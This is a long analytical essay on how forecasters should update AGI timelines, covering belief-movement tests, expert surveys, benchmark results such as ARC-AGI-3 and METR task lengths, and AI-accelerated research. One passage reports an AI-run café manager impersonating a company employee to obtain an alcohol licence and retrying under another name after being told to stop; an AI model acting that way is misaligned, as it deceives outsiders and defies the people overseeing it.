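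Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information changed their estimates too little when judging the present state and too much when forecasting future outcomes. After a breakthrough, the same person might therefore underestimate how much AI systems have improved and bring their forecast date for AGI forward too far.

People can also underreact to weak evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people do not recognise when two weak signs of a rare event are strong evidence together. For example, if an event has a 1% chance and each of two independent signs has a likelihood ratio of 10, one sign raises the chance to 9% and both raise it to 50%. Someone who sees that each sign alone leaves the event unlikely may wrongly conclude that it is still unlikely given both.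 Sceptics who dismiss AI advances one at a time risk making this mistake, but only to the extent that the advances are independent.

Reviewers of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a later study of the urn task, pointed out that people would produce a similar pattern if they pulled their estimates towards the average of all the conditions they had seen. Augenblick and colleagues give a similar explanation for the cards. If this is the cause, system neglect is a less distinctive theory, but the errors are just as large.

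### How much movement is too much?

We can test whether forecasters change their minds too much, even though nobody can calculate the right estimate of how near AGI is. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who learns something should on average become more certain. If a forecaster's estimate keeps changing a lot but the forecaster remains as unsure as before, they have probably been responding to noise.

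They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. Let *p*₀ be today's estimate and *p*₁ tomorrow's. By the conservation of expected evidence, the average of *p*₁ is *p*₀, so the expected movement is

E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀².

The expected fall in uncertainty comes to the same thing:

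*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀².

The two are equal each day, so they are equal over any longer period. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so a rational forecaster should expect a total movement of *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) over the life of a question, whatever kind of evidence turns up.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. She raises this to 40% after a breakthrough, lowers it to 15% after a disappointing year, and raises it to 50% after another breakthrough. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.35² = 0.275. This is already about three times the lifetime total she should have expected at the beginning, which was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Her uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), has also risen from 0.09 to 0.25, so she should expect a further 0.25 of movement before the question is settled.

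This does not prove that she reasoned badly, because the rule is about averages and she may have met an unusual run of evidence. By the limit that Carlsmith used, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 40%. From there, the chance of falling to 15% is at most 71%, and from 15% the chance of rising to 50% is at most 30%. Multiplying these gives at most about a 5% chance of a history like hers.

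Luck tends to average out over many forecasts. If one person forecast 200 unrelated questions, started each at 10%, and averaged 0.275 of movement per question by the time they were settled, we could be confident that she was overreacting. But 200 people forecasting AGI would not provide 200 separate tests, because they all see the same news and a misleading run of breakthroughs would mislead all of them. A good test would need many separate questions, such as whether AI will reach various milestones by given dates.

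The question must also stay the same. "AGI within ten years" means by 2036 in a 2026 forecast and by 2037 in a 2027 forecast, so a change in the answer may partly reflect the later deadline.

Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to betting on about 260,000 sporting events and to some twenty years of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The prices of such options imply probabilities for the index's value on a future date. When that date was months away, the implied probabilities moved back and forth without becoming much more certain. In the last two weeks, movement was no greater than the fall in uncertainty, and sometimes smaller. Sports betting followed the same broad pattern, even though bettors had money at stake. Forecasts of AGI are more like the options with months to run, because the answer may be years away and each day's news should provide little evidence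 about it.

### The record of forecasts

Forecasters mostly publish the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely, rather than how their probability for a fixed date has changed. The best comparison of opinion before and after a breakthrough comes from two surveys in which AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers almost identical questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from June to August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* followed in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT and seven after GPT-4.

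Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, cutting the expected wait from 38 years to 24. The surveys don't establish how much of this change was due to ChatGPT, but researchers clearly hadn't expected to learn so much in a year.

However, researchers gave a much later date for machines being able to take over every occupation. That date moved from 2164 to 2116. Machines that outperformed humans at every task could presumably take over every occupation too, so the second date should not be later than the first, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The wording of the question made about five times as much difference as everything researchers had learned since the previous survey, so it would be unwise to treat either date as a settled opinion.

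The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on questions answered in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts when AI will be able to do all the coding at an AI company, an earlier milestone than AGI.

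| When | Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts, 738 researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
| June–August 2022 | The same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2164 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| October 2023 | The same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
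| April 2025 | AI Futures Project, first model | AI does all the coding | 2027–28 |
| Late 2025 | AI Futures Project, new model | AI does all the coding | 2032 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | The same panel, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
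| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,900 people | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

All these forecasts predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they can't show how forecasters responded to either.

The dates forecast in 2026 span more than twenty years, but they are for different things. The median expert on the expert panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and the panel's median date of 2050 assumes that it will. Together, these figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median without that assumption would be later.

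### Why a date can move later while AI improves

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for when AI could do all the coding from 2027–28 to 2032, during a year in which AI systems became much better at coding. Its forecasters said the change came mostly from improving their model, which had affected their views more than new evidence had. In particular, they thought they had overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. Carlsmith also found a fault in his reasoning when he raised his estimate of the risk from AI.

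Updating an old model with new data can have the opposite effect. Davidson later built a second model, which estimated how much computing power AGI would need and how soon AI would speed up research. With his original settings, it gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

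A forecast date can also move later just because time passes. Someone who gives AGI a constant 3% chance of arriving each year always has a median about 23 years away, so their median date moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI.

Sometimes the median forecast changes because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind. If five forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2050 and 2060, the median is 2034. If the first two leave, it becomes 2050. People constantly join and leave public forecasting websites, and the two AI Impacts surveys had different numbers of respondents. In 2023, the survey's researchers checked for this problem and found that most groups they had invited responded at similar rates.

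Definitions change as well. AI Impacts warns that a 2019 survey by another team reworded many of its questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so much of the data isn't comparable. Even when the wording stays the same, people may interpret it more strictly once AI systems pass the tests they used to have in mind.

Strict criteria can have a similar effect. The Metaculus question about the first general AI system requires one system to pass several tests, including assembling a complicated model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. A forecaster could expect AI to match people at office work by 2029 and still answer 2033, because they expect robots to improve more slowly or nobody to run the tests. Higher scores in mathematics and coding would give that forecaster little reason to choose an earlier date.

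### From "slop" to "alien tool"

Opinion within the AI industry has changed faster than the estimates in any of these surveys. In the autumn of 2024, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI could be as little as ten years away. By January 2025, after OpenAI announced the results of its second reasoning model, he said "probably three to five years". Optimism faded during 2025. According to Wiblin, the new reasoning models did not seem to generalise as well as people had hoped, agents were too unreliable to use, and the public regarded GPT-5, released that August, as a flop.

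Wiblin wrote about why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but by the time he published his explanation in early 2026, their mood had changed again. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents slop and said they needed another decade. He tried the latest ones in December and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He compared them to a "powerful alien tool" that had been handed around, and called the result a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in his profession.

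The measured trend had no such reversal. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines about 40 benchmarks, began to rise two to three times faster in September 2024 and continued at that rate. The pessimism of October 2025 came during fast progress, and GPT-5 was exactly on the trend. Someone who followed only the index would have had little reason to become gloomy in the autumn or excited in the winter.

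But there is a good case that trying the new agents should have changed people's minds, because steady improvement can make a tool useful quite suddenly. In an invented example, a programming task takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an agent takes half an hour of explaining and checking, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to spend the hour. If the agent succeeds 45% of the time, delegating takes 63 minutes on average, which is slower than doing the task by hand. At 55% it takes 57 minutes, so the programmer should start delegating every task of this kind. The programmer would then work very differently, although a benchmark would show a rise of only ten percentage points.

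The programmers had also learned something they could not have learned from the index. In October, sceptics could accept that scores were rising and still doubt that this meant much for ordinary work. That doubt became harder to maintain, at least for programming, when tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave an agent alone with a substantial project. This was strong evidence for anyone who had held the doubt, so a large change of mind was reasonable. People who had trusted the trend all along should have expected something of the kind and changed their estimates much less.

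It is unclear how far this evidence applies to AGI. Karpathy's October statement was about how long agents would take to work, and his December statement was about programming. AI companies had also concentrated on coding, which suits their training methods, so they were more likely to succeed there than elsewhere even if AGI was far away.

In July, Wiblin listed the year's evidence and compared each item with what he had expected. Five items made him expect AGI sooner, including the useful agents, the AI companies' revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. One, the poor performance of AI on messy real-world tasks, made him expect it later. He did not count the growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete, because it matched his prediction. He also partly withdrew his January argument that AI's improvement came largely from spending more and more on each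 answer. A later analysis found that the cost had stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge.

All this moved his estimate about a year earlier. In January, he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, he would have been shocked to see it in 2026 and thought it plausible in 2028. Even a year may be slightly too much, because he listed better coding agents, revenue and faster research separately, though the agents probably explain much of the other two.

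Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, gave a different reason for taking short timelines seriously when he wrote, in a personal capacity in March 2026, that there were no longer "strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". Transformative AI here means AI that would transform the world, which is not quite the same as AGI. His point was partly that old evidence against its coming soon had disappeared. When such evidence disappears, anyone who relied on it should consider transformative AI more likely to come soon, even without a new breakthrough.

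The belief-movement test gives a rough idea of when swings like these become suspicious. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2036, lowers it to 10% during a period of pessimism, and raises it back to 30% during a period of excitement. That swing counts as 0.08 of movement, well below the 0.21 they should expect by the time the question is resolved, so it isn't suspicious on its own. Three such swings add up to 0.24, which is more than expected, and leave the person as uncertain as they were at the start. Wiblin calls the excitement of 2026 the third big wave of AI hype.

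The mood of the industry can seem to swing while most individuals hardly change their minds, because disappointed people tend to speak up when a product fails and impressed people when one succeeds. To find out whether individuals are overreacting, we would need to ask the same people, before and after each breakthrough, how likely they think AGI is by the same date.

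## How far should the advances since late 2024 move an estimate?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. Useful coding agents followed a year later, then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra that September. Developers made all of these advances in much the same way, by using more computing power and more training on problems whose answers software can check. The advances are therefore mostly one body of evidence about AGI, and counting each release separately would count much of that evidence several times.

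The run continued in November. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, a proposed way of defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid, and proofs about how hard certain algebraic calculations are, all within ten days. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. The results are at different stages. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks of the Riemann proof by 27 November, and the main ones all succeeded. Physicists are still debating the gravity paper, and Nathaniel Craig, who proposed the grid method, says it needs more research before it can be used.

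New forecasts accompanied these results. In October, Demis Hassabis shortened his estimate of the time until AGI to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In mid-September, Shane Legg had called it premature to say that AGI had arrived and was comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November he had moved to 65%. This raised his odds from 1 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, so he seems to have treated the autumn's advances as not quite twice as likely if minimal AGI will arrive by 2028 as if it won't.

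### What the trends add

Unlike a list of announcements, a trend includes the unremarkable releases, and it gives us an expectation to compare the next release with. Someone who followed Epoch AI's index of capabilities had one large surprise, when its growth sped up in September 2024. The releases after that mostly matched what they expected. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, since Wiblin notes that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller one.

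The choice of index also matters. When Astra came out, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compared two. Epoch AI's index put Astra clearly first, with 169 points. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the tie. Astra made up answers much less often than Sol and did better on long projects, but did worse on tests of banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. A model can evidently improve greatly on one test without improving on an average of others.

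METR's measure, the length of the tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, is easier to interpret because its unit is time. According to Wiblin, this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. METR has not been able to design tasks hard enough to measure the best models, so we know only that they often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

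Suppose the true figure was 16 hours in July 2026. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings away. Models would complete half of all year-long tasks of this kind by late 2028 at the recent pace, or by the summer of 2030 at the older pace.

If the trend holds, even a large overestimate of how long the tasks take people would not delay the date by much. The people METR timed had never seen the software they were working on, and an employee who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. The models' 16 hours might therefore correspond to less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. That factor of ten is only a little over three doublings, which would delay the date by about 13 months.

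The 50% success rate is a more serious problem. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that models always succeed at about a third of tasks of this length, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks that models sometimes complete, so an employer would still need people for the ones they never complete. METR's well-defined tasks also come only from software, cybersecurity and machine learning, which may be the fields where AI performs best.

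### How quickly the tests ran out

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in a public competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% by July 2026. A competition entry can't be compared directly with a leading commercial model, but within about a year the test went from hard to nearly useless for measuring further progress. OpenAI's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the very hard mathematics problems mentioned earlier, also leaves almost no room for a later model to do better.

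The top score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. No leading model reached 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and Astra scored 62.7% in September, all with ARC Prize's standard software. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a perfect score for Astra's successor.

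These percentages make the improvement look more sudden than it may have been. On each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%, not 10%. Imagine a model that solves every level but takes 3.6 times as many actions as the human player used for comparison. It scores 7.8%. If its successor takes 1.26 times as many, it scores 62.7%. The score has risen eightfold, although the model has become less than three times as efficient. The real models also left some levels unsolved, so this is the extreme case, but a squared score will always exaggerate gains in efficiency.

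Astra's result was more surprising to some people than to others because they had expected different things. In July Alberto pointed out that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect models to exhaust the test by the end of the year. Astra did so a few months earlier than that. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward. The score was stronger evidence for him than for someone who had extended the line, though he could reasonably ask why his expectations had been below the trend.

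Sceptics have had to give up some evidence too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited ARC-AGI-2 as an easy test that revealed the weaknesses of AI models. Sol has since scored above 90% on both that test and ARC-AGI-1. If failing ARC-AGI-2 was evidence that AGI is far off, passing it must be evidence that AGI is nearer. That evidence need not be strong, because most of what Sol needed to beat the old tests did not carry over to the new format of ARC-AGI-3, where it scored only 7.8%.

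### One model, two scores

The best-documented AGI claim of the period concerns Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. At a news conference on 3 September, Greg Brockman said that people may look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted. His remarks spread alongside Astra's score of 99.9%, which many reports compared with Sol's 7.8%.

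That comparison uses scores from two different harnesses. Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit its context window. Sol's 7.8% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW, which had made the faulty comparison in its launch coverage, still called the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% enormous.

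ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra already scored above 98% at medium effort, so raising the effort made almost no difference. Even with the effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter. So its main difficulty with the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had worked out, and extra reasoning only partly made up for that.

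Older models also benefited from this kind of software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described what the same two features did for Sol. Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built, according to TNW. Part of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% therefore came from the software rather than from Astra itself.

The true score isn't necessarily 62.7%. People remember what they tried a minute ago, and nobody thinks this makes a game too easy. ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off its main leaderboard because their designers might supply the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. With one hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. But this objection applies much less to the adapter, because it has no built-in strategy for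 particular games and any developer can use the features it relies on. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with Sol. A system built on Astra can clearly learn games like these, and the higher score is a better guide to that ability.

ARC Prize found that Astra turned the unfamiliar games in its test into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It still declined to call the model AGI, and had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Gary Marcus, who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, was delighted that Astra made them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called this a genuine advance and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected it to work best where software can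 check the answers and to run into many problems with open-ended tasks.

*Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the company had also revised several published scores around the launch. The draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the live version gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% the score at high effort, so OpenAI appears to have switched to the best setting, which hardly matters when every setting is near 100%. Among the larger changes, Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back again, and a mathematics score for Anthropic's rival model fell by almost ten points before recovering half of the loss. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Whatever the reason, a lead of a few points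 in a company's own table is too uncertain to be much evidence about AGI.

### AI that helps to build AI

If language models can improve the next language models, this run of advances differs from earlier ones in a way that could matter a great deal. Deep Blue, for example, did not help anyone design a better chess program.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's reports about its own work, which Wiblin reviewed in July. Claude wrote 80% of the code that the company adopted, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. In cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, the company found that Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. This is limited evidence of research judgement, because people's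 admitted mistakes are easy to improve on. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time, and AI models did the judging.

A lab that writes eight times as much code does less than eight times as much research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 65% as long as before, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if code appeared instantly, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results.

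The larger claim is that faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again. This feedback loop can fade or grow. If better AI first speeds up research by 20%, and the resulting progress adds another 10%, then 5%, halving each time, the total gain levels off at 40%. If each addition were larger than the last, the pace would keep rising until something else limited it.

On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Claude improved steadily for two years, then made about six months of progress in three with Mythos Preview, twice the earlier pace. But over the next two months, while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research, progress returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin suspects that Mythos jumped ahead because it was unusually large, rumoured to be perhaps five times the size of its predecessor. If so, similar jumps will come whenever a company trains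 a new largest model, with progress at the old rate in between. Two months is a short period to judge from, and Wiblin said that a new acceleration in the next release would be a big deal.

There are also reasons to think the loop might stay weak. If AI takes over the work of researchers, the shortage of chips for experiments becomes the main limit. Research problems also get harder. One researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code, but the field has needed such gains just to keep progress roughly constant. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without a radical change in pace. But people using earlier tools still had to come up with all the ideas, and an AI system with better research judgement than any person might find methods that use chips much more efficiently. The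 reports so far are consistent with either a strong feedback loop in 2027 or 2028 or a modest gain in productivity.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of tasks from 44 professions, such as estate agency and financial advice. When it appeared in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By the following summer, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's in fewer than 5% of cases. AI systems graded the later results, but less than a year earlier they too had preferred the human answers.

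AI is much worse at running a business, which mostly doesn't come with clear instructions as those tasks did. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine, the best models went from making about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. The AI-run café in Stockholm sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a San Francisco shop run by another AI manager fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

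The AI-run cafés' losses are weak evidence, since most new cafés run by people fail too. How the AI managers failed is more informative. The Stockholm manager pretended to be an employee of the company behind the experiment in order to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The San Francisco manager handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, a skill that is hard to train because the results take months to appear.

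Results from the newest model don't settle how far to move an estimate. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for two tests of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one, at less than a third of the cost. On the other, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged the new model more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

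Customers find these systems useful. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, and the company sells its models for more than they cost to run. AI is therefore more than a toy, but this is weaker evidence that AGI is near, because DuPont also got good value from its expert systems, and those did not lead to AGI. We would most like to know whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on clean tasks or falling further behind, but Wiblin could find no test that measures this.

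### Will the trend continue?

People who expect AI progress to level off often point out that exponential growth eventually bends into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts this but replies that we can't infer from it when the bend will come. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a Wharton team fitted curves to METR's data and forecast a slowdown, but the next model did not match the forecast.

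Alexander thinks a forecaster should ideally understand what drives a trend. An engineer, for example, could have worked out that the jet engines behind the last airspeed records would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h. Without such understanding, Alexander uses Lindy's law, which he applies here to the trend rather than to the wait for a new idea. He dates the present trend from 2019, so it is seven years old. The earlier formula, *t*/(*T* + *t*), then gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years.

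His rule is a good answer to someone who is sure, for no particular reason, that progress is about to stop. But the number it gives depends heavily on the start date and on whether seven years is the median or the average remaining life. The formula makes it the median, but he describes it as the average, and a version with that average gives 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years | Within ten years |
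|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT model (2017, by Alexander's dating) | 9 years | 18% | 53% |
| "Scaling era" (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| Faster pace since reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 50% | 83% |

Forecasts of AGI in the next few years often extend the faster pace, which is only two years old. If that pace ended, progress might only slow to the older rate, but AI would then become able to do year-long tasks well over a year later. Even on Alexander's dating, the trend is more likely than not to end within ten years.

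Lindy's law can give very bad estimates when we know something about a trend's limits. Over five and a half months, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028. Lindy's law gives this growth about a one in five chance of lasting that long, but the real chance is practically zero. We know less about the limits of AI progress, but the limited supply of chips is a reason to expect a slowdown around 2030, however long the trend has lasted.

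Alexander's examples also come from a list of people who predicted too early that a trend would bend. A list of people who predicted it too late would be just as easy to compile, and it would include people who forecast airspeed, where the record has stood for decades. Finally, continued growth makes AGI more likely only to the extent that the ability that is growing is one AGI needs. METR's horizons could go on doubling until models complete year-long programming projects while AI managers still lose money running cafés.

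### Combining the evidence

Suppose that in late 2024 someone put the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2036 at 10%. The numbers used below to update that estimate are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. The update is easiest if we sort the evidence since then into three groups, each with a common cause: measured abilities (the indices, the tests and the mathematics), AI's part in AI research, and performance in ordinary work, including the failures.

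| Evidence | Believer's likelihood ratio | Sceptic's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Measured abilities | 3 | 1.3 |
| AI's part in AI research | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Performance in ordinary work | 1.5 | 1 |
| Combined | 6.75 | 1.43 |
| Estimate, starting from 10% | 43% | 14% |

The believer multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 6.75 and gets 6.75 to 9, or a probability of 43%. The sceptic multiplies the same odds by 1.43 and gets 14%. A third person who reads ten impressive headlines and gives each a ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds by almost 58 and gets 87%. Each of the ten ratios is modest, but multiplying them together wrongly treats related headlines as independent evidence.

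The groups overlap too, because better coding agents raise test scores, speed up research and bring in customers. Each ratio therefore has to measure what its group adds once we know about the others. For example, the believer's 1.5 for AI research can't include Claude's skill at programming, because the 3 for measured abilities already does.

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Starting from the 2.6% that Davidson's method gives with one set of inputs, the believer reaches 15% and the sceptic just under 4%. Starting from 20%, they reach 63% and 26%. Smaller ratios would also be appropriate for someone whose starting estimate already assumed fast progress, since the advances would have surprised them less.

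### What each side has to believe

More than half of the gap between the two people's ratios comes from the measured abilities. To defend a ratio of 3, the believer might say that a run like this had a 60% chance of happening if AGI is near and only a 20% chance if it is far. They must think that progress across mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games would be unusual if something essential were missing. They also have to accept that if abilities had stalled after 2024, they should have lowered their estimate from 10% to about 5%.

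The sceptic might give the same run a 65% chance if AGI is near and 50% if it is far. They have a reasonable explanation for why it was so likely even if AGI is far. Companies spent vast sums on exactly the tasks that software can check, and progress in chess stayed narrow under similar conditions. But a sceptic who says in 2026 that all this was to be expected should be able to show that they expected something like it in 2024, and many sceptics then expected much less.

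On AI research, the believer must expect the feedback loop to strengthen, although Anthropic's index has shown no lasting change of pace. The sceptic must expect limited chips and harder problems to offset most of the gains. On ordinary work, the believer is betting that skills learned on checkable tasks will spread to other tasks, and that the AI-run shops are early versions of something that will soon work. The sceptic, with a ratio of 1, gives the useful agents and the failed shop managers equal weight as evidence in opposite directions.

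Several observations in the next year or two could help decide between these views. The two sides expect different results from Andon Labs' businesses, and Wiblin says that if they made a profit in competition with human managers, that would be a really big reason for him to expect AGI sooner. A lasting rise in the pace of Anthropic's index would support the believer's view of AI research, unless a much larger model explained it. Several more releases at the old pace, with AI doing ever more of the work, would support the sceptic's view. Further famous proofs would help little, because both sides expect AI to be very good at mathematics. Wiblin would make an exception for proofs that came from a sudden new way of seeing a problem, since nobody trains models directly to have such insights.

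The next ARC test, ARC-AGI-4, may come first. It is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Alberto's *GPT-6 Astra*. The useful scores will be those of models that companies finished before they could see the test. Suppose the believer gives a 60% chance that one of these models will score above 50% with the standard harness, and the sceptic gives 10%. Someone who found the two views equally plausible should then give the believer's view a probability of 86% if a model scores that high, and 31% if none does. A high score a year later would be much weaker evidence for the believer's view, because both sides have seen how quickly companies can master a test once they know what is in it.

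## What does it cost to take every wave for the last, or to dismiss them all?

Funders, hospitals and students have to decide what to pay for, whom to train and what to study while people still disagree about how near AGI is. They can expect too much or too little. The best-known consequence of expecting too much is an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest leave the field after it fails to deliver what it promised.

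### Broken promises and AI winters

Popular histories date the first AI winter to 1974–1980 and largely blame James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, had asked Lighthill for a survey of AI to help it decide which projects to support. The *Lighthill Report* (1972) presented the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading. Lighthill approved of research on factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he dismissed most of the work that tried to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

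The usual account is that British support for AI then collapsed because researchers had promised too much, but the Council had its own aims. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, found that it steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he might have judged AI harshly even if nobody had exaggerated. Exaggeration did make the field easier to attack, because researchers had presented narrow results as steps towards general intelligence and a critic only had to challenge that connection.

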